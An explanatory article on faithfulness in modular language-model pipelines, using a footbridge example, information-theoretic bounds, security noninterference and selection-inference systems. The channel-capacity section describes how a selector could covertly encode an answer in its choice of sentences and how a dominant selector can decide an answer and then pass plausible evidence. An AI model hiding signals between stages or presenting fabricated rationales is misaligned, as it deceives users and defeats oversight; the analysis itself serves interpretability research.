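# Information-flow faithfulness and reasoning faithfulness in modular language-model pipelines

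## What are modular language-model pipelines, and what two things can "faithful" mean?

A modular language-model pipeline carries out a task through a fixed sequence of separate calls to a language model, in which later calls receive text that earlier calls wrote or chose. In question answering over long documents, a typical use, one call picks out the evidence and another answers from that evidence alone. A person who wants to know where the answer came from can read the evidence. Researchers often call such systems "faithful by construction", but the phrase can mean two things. It can mean that the document could have affected the answer only through the evidence that the answering call received. It can also mean that the evidence explains how the system arrived at the answer, which the first property does not guarantee.

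### From one call to several

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces more text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. In a single call, the user puts the whole document and the question into one prompt and gets an answer back. The model computes that answer through billions of arithmetic operations on unlabeled numbers. Researchers call the model opaque because nobody can tell from the prompt and the answer why it gave that answer.

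In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before the answer. The steps give the user more to look at and often read like a derivation. But the model still produces everything in one call, with the full document in the prompt, and nothing forces the answer to depend on the steps. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the text may present a valid path to the solution without being the path that the computation took, and that it may leave out factors that changed the answer.

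A modular language-model pipeline splits a task into steps. *AI Chains* (2021) introduced the term "chaining" for feeding the output of one model step into the next, along with a system that let people inspect and edit what passed between the steps. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) describes a pipeline more formally as a directed graph without cycles, where each node is a module and an arrow from module *u* to module *v* means that *v* receives *u*'s output. Inside each module, code inserts the inputs into a prompt template, sends the prompt to a language model, and forwards the response, sometimes after cleaning it up.

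People use pipelines partly in the hope that a system divided into modules will be easier to understand than an undivided one. According to *PARM* (2026), pipelines have become more prominent with large language models, and splitting a task into modules improves its "interpretability and manageability". Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) made a stronger claim in *Selection-Inference*. Their method alternates between a call that selects facts and a call that draws a conclusion from them, and they described the record of those calls as a "causal" reasoning trace that matters for safety and trust.

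The simplest pipeline of this kind has two stages. The *selector* reads the full source and chooses or writes the evidence. The *answerer* produces the answer from what it receives. The *passed text* is everything one stage passes to the next, including its order, length and format. The answerer works in *isolation* if it receives the passed text and its own fixed prompt but nothing else from the source.

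### A footbridge and two sentences

In an invented example, a town's engineers have written a report of 20 numbered sentences about a footbridge, and a resident wants to know why the council closed the bridge in March. The question has four answer options: (A) flood damage to the piers, (B) rust in the hangers (the steel rods that hold up the deck), (C) scheduled repainting, and (D) a dispute over who owns the bridge.

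The selector receives the report, the question and the options. It passes on two sentences:

- Sentence 7: "In February inspectors found that rust had removed 14 percent of the thickness of two hangers."
- Sentence 15: "The safety code requires closure when any hanger has lost more than 10 percent of its thickness."

The answerer receives a prompt containing these two sentences, the question, the options and an instruction to pick one. It returns option B. The other 18 sentences never enter its prompt. They include sentence 3, which describes a flood in January, and sentence 18, which quotes a council press notice giving rust as the reason for the closure. The resident's screen shows "B" with sentences 7 and 15 underneath.

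The resident looking at that screen would presumably believe that the system went through the report, found that these two sentences bore on the question, and concluded from their meaning that rust was the reason. A careful human assistant would work that way, and the screen's layout suggests that the system does too.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists beliefs of this kind that a person might reasonably hold about a highlighted passage: that it supports the decision, that it suffices for the decision, that it was selected before the decision, and that it contains all the information behind the decision. Not all of these beliefs are compatible. Some belong to what the paper calls summarizing, in which the passage condenses the document with no answer in mind and the answer comes afterwards. Others belong to evidencing, in which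 an answer already exists and the passage supports it. A resident who knows that the selector runs before the answerer will naturally assume summarizing. This habit of reading intentions into a mechanical process is called social attribution, and people do it with models much as they do with each other.

People also act on what a highlight appears to show. Jacovi and Goldberg describe three uses of a highlight, and all of them apply to the footbridge. A resident who suspects the flood can dispute the answer by arguing that the system skipped sentence 3, or that sentences 7 and 15 don't support B. A developer who learns that B is wrong can debug the system by asking whether it picked the wrong sentences or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. A resident with no opinion can take B as advice, and trust it more because measurements and a safety code look like the right sort of evidence.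 If B did not come from the two sentences in the way it appears to, the first resident disputes the wrong thing, the developer repairs the wrong stage, and the second resident's extra trust has no basis.

### Faithful and plausible

A rationale is an excerpt from the input that a system offers as the reason for its output. The modern version goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which requires the chosen words to form a short, coherent piece of text and to suffice on their own for nearly the same prediction as the full input. In one of its examples, a reviewer gives a beer five stars for its look, and the rationale for that rating is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes rationales of this kind, also called highlights, from two other common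 forms of explanation, free-text explanations and chains of thought.

Free-text explanations that a system writes after it has answered have a poor reputation because they may not reflect how the system reached its answer. In the footbridge case, suppose one call returns B and the resident then sends a follow-up prompt, "Why B?" The model will very likely produce a fluent paragraph about rust and the safety code, whether or not those facts affected the original answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses a more elaborate version, in which researchers attach an extra component to a model and train it on explanations that people wrote. This training rewards text that resembles a human explanation, without ever comparing the text with the computation that produced the answer.

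Training a single model to predict and explain together does not help much either. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) showed that such models can produce both "There is a dog in the image" and "There is no dog in the image" about the same image. Either the explanations misdescribe how the model decides, or the model decides badly, and we cannot tell which from the sentences alone. Still, the results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) indicate that explanations from models help other models predict what the explained model will do.

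The vocabulary for the problem comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Plausibility* is how convincing the interpretation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing them is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge would have been more careful with no explanation.

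An explanation can be useful without being faithful. In one thought experiment, a system marks words in its input as important. It marks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People using the system would make better decisions, because the more plausible-looking markings go with the correct answers, but the markings would still misrepresent how the system decides. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

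The resident can't check faithfulness by reading sentences 7 and 15 closely, because human judgment of an explanation measures its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

### How "the only input" came to count as faithful

If explanations written after a prediction cannot be trusted, one response is to build the system so that it has to use the explanation to make the prediction. Lei and colleagues had already built their model from two components, a "generator" that picks words and an "encoder" that predicts from those words. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) presented this separation as an advantage.

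Jain and colleagues started from a defect in heat maps, which color each input word by its supposed importance. In a modern network, the internal representation of any one word may contain information from every other word in the text, so a bright patch over "rust" does not establish that the prediction depended on "rust". Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting the text before the predicting network receives it. In their method, FRESH, a support model trained on full texts gives each word an importance score. An extractor uses the scores to select a snippet, for instance by keeping the highest-scoring fifth of the words. A separate classifier then learns and predicts from snippets only. The scores don't need to be faithful to anything, and the classifier can be arbitrarily complex. They argue that the snippet is a faithful explanation "because this was the only text available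 to the predictor".

In the notation of Jacovi and Goldberg, where *x* is the input, the selector *m*ₛ outputs a mask with a one for each word to keep and a zero for each word to drop, and the predictor *m*ₚ works on what remains:

*m*(*x*) = *m*ₚ(*m*ₛ(*x*) ⊙ *x*)

The symbol ⊙ stands for applying the mask to the text. They write that the literature accepts a highlight as faithful if the highlighted text was "provably the only input to the predictor". The later paper *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) uses FRESH for comparison and describes its rationales as "assumed to be inherently faithful".

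Jacovi and Goldberg defined faithfulness in terms of the model's *reasoning process*, whereas Jain and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it reflects the *information* that the model actually used. Knowing which information was available to the predictor is useful and sometimes enough. If a lender wants to be sure that its classifier never received an applicant's gender, a snippet that omits it is strong evidence, though the other words may give it away. But knowing the information is still much less than knowing the reasoning. At the end of their paper, Jain and colleagues concede that their approach cannot readily explain why the extractor chose a particular rationale, and that they do not clearly understand how the classifier uses it.

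At nearly the same time, Jacovi and Goldberg urged researchers to treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking, and to hold models described this way to the same standard as explanations added afterwards.

### The two guarantees

*Information-flow faithfulness* is the guarantee that the source can affect the answer only through the passed text. In the footbridge case, suppose someone rewrote sentence 3 so that the flood never happened. If the selector still passed on sentences 7 and 15 unchanged, the answerer would receive the same input. An engineer can confirm the guarantee by reading the code that assembles the answerer's prompt, without needing to know how language models work internally.

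The word "through" needs some care. It does not mean that the other 18 sentences had no effect, because they may have affected which sentences the selector picked. Camburu gives a tiny made-up model that shows how far this can go. It scores the sentiment of a text, and whenever the text contains "very good", its selector passes on only the word "very" and its predictor returns the top score. The word "good" was essential, and the rationale omits it. Yet the predictor received nothing except the rationale, so information-flow faithfulness holds. (The exact statement of what isolation guarantees needs some probability notation, which the next section supplies.)

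A system has *reasoning faithfulness* if the account a reader draws from the stated evidence matches how the system reached its answer. In the footbridge example, the resident concludes that the system found two relevant sentences and inferred B from them. That account is true only if the selector had not already determined the answer, the answerer used the passed text for its meaning, and each step the system states follows from the ones before.

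The selector received the question and all four options, so nothing in the design prevents it from answering the question itself. It might have picked option B from the press notice in sentence 18, then passed sentences 7 and 15 to the answerer because they would lead it to B as well. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. The resident would then believe that the answer rests on the inspectors' measurements, when it rests on what the press office wrote. If sentence 18 had named repainting as the reason, the selector might have passed along two sentences about the painting schedule, and the answerer would have returned C with evidence that looked just as good.

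Now suppose that the selector worked as intended. The answerer could still have returned B because the word "rust" appears in both sentence 7 and option B, in which case the safety code in sentence 15 played no part. Or it could have returned B because bridges in its training data usually close because of rust, and would have done so without any evidence. Or the answer could depend on some feature of the passed text that no reader would notice, such as its punctuation or sentence order, which would make the evidence a Trojan explanation. Jain and colleagues' two concessions, about why the extractor chose a rationale and how the classifier used it, correspond to these failures in the selector and the answerer.

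The requirement on steps applies when the system writes steps. For example, the answerer might write: "Two hangers have lost 14 percent of their thickness. The code requires closure above 10 percent. So the code required the council to close the bridge." This conclusion follows from the steps above it. If the limit in sentence 15 were changed to 20 percent and the answerer still concluded that the code required the closure, the conclusion would no longer follow. Option B might still be correct, since the council may have closed the bridge out of caution, but a resident who relied on the steps would have learned something false about the safety code.

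All of these failures can happen even when the answerer receives nothing from the report except sentences 7 and 15, because isolation limits only what goes into a stage and the failures occur inside it.

"Faithful" also has an older sense, distinct from both of these guarantees. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in work on text generation, an output is faithful when the supplied input supports it. If the answerer had returned D, the ownership dispute, based on sentences 7 and 15, the answer would be unfaithful in this sense, but the pipeline would still have full information-flow faithfulness.

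Information-flow faithfulness is also close to a yes-or-no matter, whereas reasoning faithfulness comes in degrees. The code either let another part of the report into the answerer's prompt or did not. But an explanation loses information by simplifying the computation it describes, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the two are bound to diverge for some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For the footbridge pipeline, that would mean asking for which kinds of question the resident's account is accurate enough to rely on. It might be reliable when the answer is a measurement that appears only in this report, and unreliable when the model could have guessed the answer without reading anything.

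## What does it guarantee that a stage saw only the text passed to it?

If the answering stage saw only the passed text, the source can influence the answer only through that text. To state this exactly in terms of probability, let *X* be the source, *Z* the passed text and *Y* the answer. All three are random variables, because reports differ and language models usually choose their tokens partly by chance. The models' weights (the numbers that training produced) and the prompt templates stay fixed. In the footbridge pipeline, *X* is the 20-sentence report, *Z* is the two sentences with their order and layout, and *Y* is one of four letters.

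### The missing arrow

The selector turns a report *x* into passed text *z* with some probability *p*(*z* | *x*). The answerer turns *z* into an answer *y* with probability *p*(*y* | *z*). The second expression does not contain *x*, because the answerer never receives the report. For a given report, the probability of getting both this passed text and this answer is the product:

*p*(*z*, *y* | *x*) = *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *z*)

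Dividing both sides by *p*(*z* | *x*) leaves

*p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) = *p*(*y* | *z*)

Someone who knows the passed text can't predict the answer any better by reading the rest of the report. In statistical terms, the answer *Y* is conditionally independent of the report *X* given the passed text *Z*.

A causal graph expresses the same fact with an arrow from one variable to another wherever changing the first can directly change the second. The pipeline's graph has an arrow from *X* to *Z* for the selector and one from *Z* to *Y* for the answerer, but none from *X* to *Y*. Chain-of-thought prompting in a single call does have an arrow from *X* to *Y*, because the document is still in the prompt when the model produces its answer. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, call this arrow an "architectural escape hatch", since it lets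 a model bypass the reasoning it has just written. They remove the arrow by training a model to write out its reasoning about a question and then answer from that reasoning with the question removed. "Markovian" refers to a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it, as in *X* → *Z* → *Y*.

### Why the answerer cannot recover what the selector dropped

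The missing arrow limits how much the answer can reveal about the source. This is measured by mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The unit is the bit. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question gives 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, and learning which of four equally likely options is correct gives 2 bits.

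For any chain *X* → *Z* → *Y*,

*I*(*X*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*)

This is the data processing inequality, and its proof takes only a few lines. The information that *Z* and *Y* together carry about *X* can be added up in either order, starting with *Z* or starting with *Y*:

*I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*)

The second term on the left is the information the answer adds about the source once the passed text is known. Conditional independence makes this term zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so *I*(*X*; *Y*) can't exceed *I*(*X*; *Z*).

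Even a capable answerer cannot restore information about the report that the selector left out. Suppose the four causes of closure are equally common in a collection of reports, and the selector's two sentences always rule out two causes and leave the other two equally likely. The passed text then carries 1 bit about the cause, and any answerer that chooses between the two remaining causes will be right about half the time. If an answerer were right 80 percent of the time over many such reports, that would be a reason to look for a second route from the report to the answer.

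The inequality holds for any kind of answerer, from a lookup table to a language model with hundreds of billions of weights, so an engineer can't infer from it how the answerer used the passed text.

### Editing the source

If the answerer sees only the text passed to it, rewriting the rest of the source does not change its distribution of answers. Suppose the selector passes on sentences 7 and 15 of 20. An experimenter saves them exactly as passed, rewrites the other 18, and gives the saved text to the answerer again. If the answerer returned B in 96 of 100 runs before the edit, it should return B at about the same rate afterwards. A single run may still come out differently because the model samples its tokens.

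The prediction can fail if the experimenter edits the report and then reruns the whole pipeline. Suppose sentence 11, which the selector did not pass on, gives the cost of the inspection, and the experimenter changes it to "Contractors replaced both worn hangers two weeks before the closure." The selector may now pass on sentence 11, and the answerer may choose a different option because it has new evidence that rust was no longer the problem. In causal terms, the report has no *direct* effect on the answer, but its *total* effect, which includes any effect through the selector, can be of any size.

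The choice of sentences can also carry information about the sentences left out. If a selector reliably passes on any sentence about flood damage to the piers, then receiving only two sentences about rust suggests that the report contains no such sentence. So an answerer that never received sentence 3 may still be able to infer something about it.

### What has to be true of the code

All of this assumes that the answerer receives nothing else that varies with the report. An engineer has to check several conditions in the code:

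- The two calls have separate contexts. If the program asks for the answer as the next turn of the selector's conversation, the full report is still in the prompt.
- The stages share no memory or tools that could carry the source. The answerer must not be able to open the file, search the report, or read notes that the selector saved.
- The answerer's fixed prompt carries nothing about the source. A template that inserts the report's title, such as "Corrosion in the hangers of the Mill Lane footbridge", breaks this condition. So does code that picks worked examples for the prompt because they resemble the report.
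- No later step looks back at the source. If the program reruns the answerer until its answer agrees with that of another call that read the full report, then the final answer depends on the report by a second route, even though every answering call was isolated.
- The stages draw their random numbers separately. If they share them, the report and the passed text together can reveal something about the numbers that the answerer will use, and the equation no longer holds exactly. In practice this matters much less than the other conditions.

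The same model can run both stages without breaking any of these conditions, as long as its weights don't change between the calls. Viteri and colleagues use a single network for both.

Rerunning the answerer is easy to overlook because pipeline diagrams usually show the calls and leave out the code that decides when to make them. Computer security has an older example of this mistake. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains why Bell and La Padula's access-control model permitted insecure flows. The model restricted the movement of information through the objects it recognized, such as files, but it did not count its own access table as an object, so information could move through the mechanism that enforced the rules.

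The guarantee does not cover knowledge stored in the answerer's weights. If the training data included a newspaper article about the footbridge, the model can return B from memory, whatever the passed text contains.

The engineer also has to decide whether the question counts as part of the source. In the footbridge case it seems natural to say no, because the resident asks the question and the report exists without it. But if a test-writer composed the question and its four options after reading the report, the options may reveal something about the report, such as that it mentions hangers. The guarantee must then be conditioned on the question. Given the question and the passed text, the answer is independent of the rest of the report, and the data processing inequality holds with the question fixed throughout.

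A school arithmetic problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so isolating the answerer is meaningless unless the question is withheld. Viteri and colleagues therefore remove the question. Creswell and colleagues also withhold it from the call that draws conclusions, although their tasks come with a separate set of facts. The claim that an answerer "saw only the evidence" can be made whether or not it also saw the question, so readers need to know which was the case.

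### Noninterference

Computer scientists were studying what one part of a system can learn about another decades before anyone built pipelines from language models. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined *noninterference* for a machine whose users issue commands and see outputs. A group of users does not interfere with a given user if deleting the group's commands from any sequence of commands never changes that user's output. For example, if a file did not exist at the start, and other people's commands to create and change it do not interfere with a user, then that user's output will still show that the file doesn't exist after the others have created it.

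Plain noninterference between the report and the answerer would be useless in a pipeline, since it would require the same answer for every report. Rushby's channel control is a better comparison. His main example is a message encryption device. Readable messages arrive on the Red side. Their bodies pass through an encryption unit, while their headers, which network switches must be able to read, go around it through a Bypass. The Black side recombines the two parts and sends them out. The designer wants information to travel from Red to Black only through the encryption unit or the Bypass. Forbidding Red from interfering with Black is too strong, since all of Black's data comes from Red, and permitting it is too weak, since Red could then communicate with Black directly.

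Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's attempt to express such a policy was incorrect, and he credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory version. Their version changes the deletion rule to remove Red's commands only if no permitted intermediary acts after them. In the footbridge case, an edit to the report may affect the answer only if the selector runs after the edit. This matches what the experimenter found by saving and reusing sentences 7 and 15.

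Security researchers also acknowledge what such a policy leaves out. Rushby remarks in a footnote that specifying what the encryption unit and the Bypass must do is a separate problem. A Bypass that copied every message body into the header would obey the policy but make the encryption pointless. Goguen and Meseguer set aside the case in which somebody infers forbidden information from information they are allowed to have. The selector is like the Bypass, because isolation forces everything to go through it but does not restrict what it sends.

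### Measuring the channel in bits

Clarkson, Myers and Schneider observe in *Belief in Information Flow* that traditional security policies tend either to forbid a flow or to allow any amount of it through an approved release mechanism, which can lead to unbounded leakage. They contrast these with quantitative policies, such as a rule that a program may leak at most *k* bits each time it runs. Isolation is the kind that allows any amount, because it does not limit how much information the text passed to a stage can carry.

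Applying such a rule requires measuring how much information an output reveals. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (Heusser and Malacaria, 2010) begins with a password checker that outputs only "yes" or "no". If the password is a random 64-bit string, one guess reveals about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. If the guess is as likely to be right as wrong, the output reveals 1 bit, the most that two possible outputs can reveal. A program's *channel capacity* is the most its output can reveal under any input probabilities. For a program without randomness, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs that an observer can tell apart. A program with only one distinguishable output has a capacity of zero, which is noninterference.

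Randomness in a language model's output can't raise the upper limit on leakage. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that leakage never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Leakage reaches that limit only when the input determines the output and all possible outputs are equally likely.

In the footbridge pipeline, suppose that code forces the selector to pass exactly two sentences, copied word for word, in the order of the report and in a standard layout. For one given report, the selector then has

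(20 × 19) / 2 = 190

possible choices, and log₂ 190 is about 7.6 bits. A choice among four answers takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The 7.6 bits measure only what the selector can express by choosing. The wording of the sentences tells the answerer more about the report, which is what the sentences are there for.

The selector could therefore use its choice of sentences to signal an answer letter to the answerer. Suppose both stages use a rule that adds the numbers of the two sentences and takes the remainder after division by 4, with 1, 2, 3 and 0 standing for A, B, C and D. Sentences 7 and 15 add up to 22, which leaves a remainder of 2, so they signal B. At least 45 of the 190 pairs signal each letter, so a selector signalling B could search 45 pairs for one that also reads like good evidence. The answerer would need the sentence numbers and the rule, and this example isn't meant to suggest that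 ordinary models use this particular code. But there are enough pairs to make such a code possible, and selectors trained together with their answerers can learn to use one.

Looser formats let the selector encode more information. If it may also choose the order of its two sentences, it has 380 options, or about 8.6 bits. If it may pass any subset of the 20 sentences, it has 2²⁰ options, or 20 bits. Even when the two sentences are fixed, a selector that controls their order and whether a blank line separates them can produce four different texts, one for each answer. The resident would see sentences 7 and 15 every time. Code that sorts the sentences and standardizes the layout closes this channel, but the selector can still choose among the 190 pairs.

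A selector that writes free text can convey far more information. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can carry up to log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so 100 tokens can carry about 1,560 bits. Most of those sequences would be gibberish, but even if only two continuations read naturally at each token, 100 tokens could carry 100 bits, enough to encode the answers to 50 four-way questions. Free text can also state the answer outright or contain facts that aren't in the report. Verbatim selection prevents invented facts, but the selector can still pass sentence 18, in which the press office gives the reason for the closure.

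A small measured leak isn't reassuring either. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that mutual information is an average, which suits a channel used many times but not an observer who receives one or a few outputs. Suppose a selector passes uninformative sentences for 99 reports in 100 and states the answer for the other one. If the four answers are equally likely, its sentences carry only 0.02 bits about the answer on average, but the selector still determined the answer that one resident received.

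A designer can't make the channel too narrow for the answer and still have a working pipeline. For the answerer to always identify the right one of four equally likely causes, its answer must carry 2 bits of information about the report, and by the data processing inequality the passed text must carry at least as many. Any channel wide enough for an honest selector to pass the evidence is therefore also wide enough for the bare letter. Narrowing the channel can stop the selector from sending other things, such as an applicant's full history when the answerer only needs their income, but it can't block the answer while letting the evidence through.

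Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own system. When the text to be predicted is longer than the reasoning, as in their experiments on continuing Wikipedia articles, the length limit alone prevents the model from copying the target into the reasoning. In question answering, the answer is shorter than the reasoning, so the limit doesn't prevent this. They argue instead that the model can't reliably work out the answer while it is still reading the question, so it has to do so in the written reasoning. This argument is plausible for long sums. Before training, their model listed all the numbers and wrote down a wrong total, but after training it added them one at a time. The argument is much less plausible for the footbridge example, where a model can find the answer by reading sentence 18.

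They also offer evidence against a private code shared by the two stages. Reasoning that one model wrote helped several others answer, including GPT-2, an old model they consider too weak to decode anything sophisticated. This doesn't count against a selector that chooses the answer first and then writes it in ordinary English, because GPT-2 could read that too.

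## What do selection-inference systems guarantee?

A selection-inference system repeats the two-stage design at every step of an argument, with one model call choosing statements and another drawing a conclusion from them. If code copies the chosen statements word for word, every premise is either in the source or an earlier conclusion. The design can't guarantee that a conclusion follows from its premises, and it doesn't restrict how the selector chooses them.

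### The loop

Creswell and colleagues designed selection-inference after testing DeepMind's Gopher models on 50 reasoning tasks. The models did fairly well when a problem needed one inference and poorly when it needed several in a row. Even the largest, with 280 billion weights, averaged only 13.6 percent above chance on the multiple-choice logic tasks. So they used a model only for single steps and a program to chain the steps together.

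The program starts with a list of statements *C*₀, which is the source, and a question *q*. Each round *t* then has three operations:

1. The selector receives the current list and the question, and returns a few statements *s*ₜ from the list.
2. The inference module receives *s*ₜ and writes one new sentence *i*ₜ. Its prompt also contains five worked examples, but neither the question nor any earlier step.
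3. The program adds the new sentence to the list, so that *C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ ∪ {*i*ₜ}.

One of their worked examples has the statements "Dave is smart", "If Dave is smart then Dave is nice" and "Nice people are quiet", and asks whether "Dave is not quiet" is true. The selector should first choose the two statements about Dave, from which the inference module should write "Dave is nice". In the next round, the selector can choose that sentence and "Nice people are quiet", and the inference module can conclude "Dave is quiet", which makes "Dave is not quiet" false.

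When Creswell and colleagues let the selector write out its choice freely, it often made up facts. They instead used a program that scores each statement in the list by the probability the model assigns it as the next piece of text, appends the most probable statement to the prompt, and scores the list again. The selector can then output only sentences already in the list.

A statement's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, which puts long statements at a disadvantage. If a 10-token statement averages −0.5 per token and a 25-token statement averages −0.3, their totals are −5 and −7.5. The short statement is then selected as evidence partly because it is short, even though the long one's tokens are more probable on average.

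The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds, and the last conclusion counts as the answer. On ProofWriter, a synthetic set of logic puzzles in plain English, the experimenters ran a three-step puzzle for three rounds, but someone with a new question would not know how many rounds it needs. The ProofWriter scoring returns "true" if a conclusion matches the statement in question and "false" if none does, so a loop that reached only irrelevant conclusions would return "false" without refuting the statement.

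### What "causal" covers

Creswell and colleagues call the trace causal because "each step follows from, and depends on, the previous step". Following from the previous step and depending on it are separate claims, and the design supports only part of one of them.

The inference module receives nothing but *s*ₜ and its fixed prompt, so

*p*(*i*ₜ | *C*ₜ, *q*, *s*ₜ) = *p*(*i*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

This is the same conditional independence as in the footbridge pipeline, now at every round, so each conclusion depends on the selected statements, which need not include the previous conclusion. In one example from Creswell and colleagues, the question is what color Greg the lion is. In the first round the system concludes that swans are often gray. In the next it finds a white lion called Brian and concludes that lions are often white. They reasonably present this as recovery from an error, but the second step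 did not depend on the first.

"Follows from" is a claim about logic, and it fails in one of the printed traces. The selector chose the rule "If Erin is smart and Erin is rough then Erin is white", along with the facts that Erin is green and rough. The inference module wrote "Erin is white", but nothing in the source establishes that Erin is smart. The conclusion is still true, because the source also contains the rule "Rough things are white", but the selector didn't choose that rule. It looks as if the inference module copied the "then" part of the selected rule without checking the "if" part.

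In another example, the question is what color Julius the rhino is, and the source mentions two white rhinos and one green one. The selector chose the green rhino, and the inference module concluded that Julius is green. Creswell and colleagues count this as a strength of the method, since a reader can see which rhino the answer rests on. But the trace does not show why the selector chose that rhino over the two white ones, and that choice decided the answer.

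Splitting the work between selection and inference made small models more accurate. Across ten tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.75 percent in the selection-inference loop, 41.32 percent with chain-of-thought prompting and 2.94 percent when it answered directly. A 280-billion-parameter model scored 44.03 percent with chain-of-thought prompting. These scores measure whether the answers were correct, not whether the traces explain them.

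### Connected and valid traces

Later in 2022, Creswell and Shanahan, in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, stated what a good trace is in four definitions:

1. A reasoning step is a pair ⟨*s*, *i*⟩, where *s* is a set of statements (the selection) and *i* is a statement (the inference).
2. A reasoning trace is a pair ⟨*C*, *T*⟩, where *C* is a set of statements (the source) and *T* is a sequence of steps.
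3. A trace is *connected* if every statement in every selection is either in *C* or is the inference of an earlier step.
4. A trace is *valid* if it is connected and every inference follows logically from its selection.

A few lines of code can check whether a trace is connected by comparing strings, but checking whether it is valid requires judging what the sentences mean.

In the footbridge report, the one-step trace from sentences 7 and 15 to "The safety code required the closure of the bridge" is valid. A trace from sentence 7 alone to "The council closed the bridge because of rust" is connected but invalid. It reads well and may be true, but sentence 7 contains nothing about the council's reasons. No valid trace leads from sentences 7 and 15 to option B, because a legal duty to close a bridge doesn't prove why the council closed it. The best answer to many ordinary questions is the most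 likely explanation, which doesn't follow by logic alone.

None of the definitions mentions the final answer. A trace ends with an inference, and another component has to turn that inference into an answer such as "B" or "true".

### Labels, the halter and the search

Creswell and Shanahan's system uses 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla models, fine-tuned separately for each role. The selector now writes labels instead of scoring statements. For example, it writes "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1", and code replaces each label with the sentence it stands for.

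A component called the halter decides when to stop. After each round, it receives the question and the latest inference, with the prompt "Do you know the answer?" If it returns "no", the loop continues. If it returns "yes", it is then prompted with the inference and the answer options, but not the question, to choose the option closest to the inference. If the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds, the system returns "Unknown". This improves on a fixed number of rounds because the system can decline to answer.

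The last component is a value function, a model that receives the source, the question and the trace so far, and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. Creswell and Shanahan trained it on correct proofs and on copies in which they had replaced one supporting statement with a random one. The value function guides a beam search. The system generates *P* candidate first steps and keeps the best *B*. It then repeatedly generates *P* continuations of each kept trace and keeps the best *B* of the resulting *B* × *P* traces, until all the kept traces have halted. On ProofWriter puzzles that need five steps, the search raised accuracy from 38.4 to 63.4 percent.

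In that training, a step counts as correct only if it is logically valid and lies on the shortest proof in the dataset. The value function therefore learned what the dataset's proofs look like as well as which steps are logically valid. The trace it rated highest contains the same step three times in a row. Creswell and Shanahan explain that ProofWriter's own proofs often repeat steps.

### What the design guarantees and what it assumes

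The labels guarantee a connected trace unless an output is in the wrong format. Creswell and Shanahan's system made up facts in 0 to 1 percent of problems on EntailmentBankQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions that each come with a list of facts. They think those cases were malformed selections that a filter could catch. A baseline that wrote a proof and an answer in a single call made up facts in 60 percent of problems when the list included distracting facts. On ProofWriter, though, no system made up facts in more than 4 percent of problems, so the labels made little difference.

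Creswell and Shanahan write that their system is guaranteed to produce valid traces if the inference module always infers correctly. They acknowledge that this is an assumption and that they "cannot guarantee that all reasoning steps will be logically correct". They also mention that if the selector picks two unrelated statements, the inference module may draw a nonsensical conclusion.

The assumption is more reasonable for some texts than for others. Given correct selections from ProofWriter, the inference module produced the expected conclusion at least 99.9 percent of the time. On EntailmentBankQA, only 64 percent of its inferences were similar enough to the reference conclusion to pass an automatic check. The check compares wording and meaning, not logic, so some of the other 36 percent may have been valid. But if 64 percent were the true rate of valid inferences and errors were independent,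 only about a quarter of three-step traces would contain no errors.

The halter can also fail to match the final inference to the right answer. When Creswell and Shanahan gave it perfect proofs from EntailmentBankQA, it returned the right option 88.8 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, a correct trace would have been followed by a wrong answer or "Unknown".

### What the experiments tested

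Two experiments tested whether the answers depend on the source. For EntailmentBankQA, Creswell and Shanahan replaced each question's facts with those of another question. The accuracy of their system without search fell from 72.4 to 9.4 percent. The accuracy of the two single-call baselines fell from 64.6 to 30.0 percent and from 50.0 to 23.0 percent.

Part of this gap arises because the paper's system could return "Unknown", which never counts as correct, while the baselines had to choose an option every time. The questions in the paper's examples have four options, so blind guessing would score about 25 percent, close to the baselines' 30.0 and 23.0. Users would still want a system to decline to answer when it lacks evidence, so the result is good, but it is weaker evidence that the baselines were "cheating" from stored knowledge.

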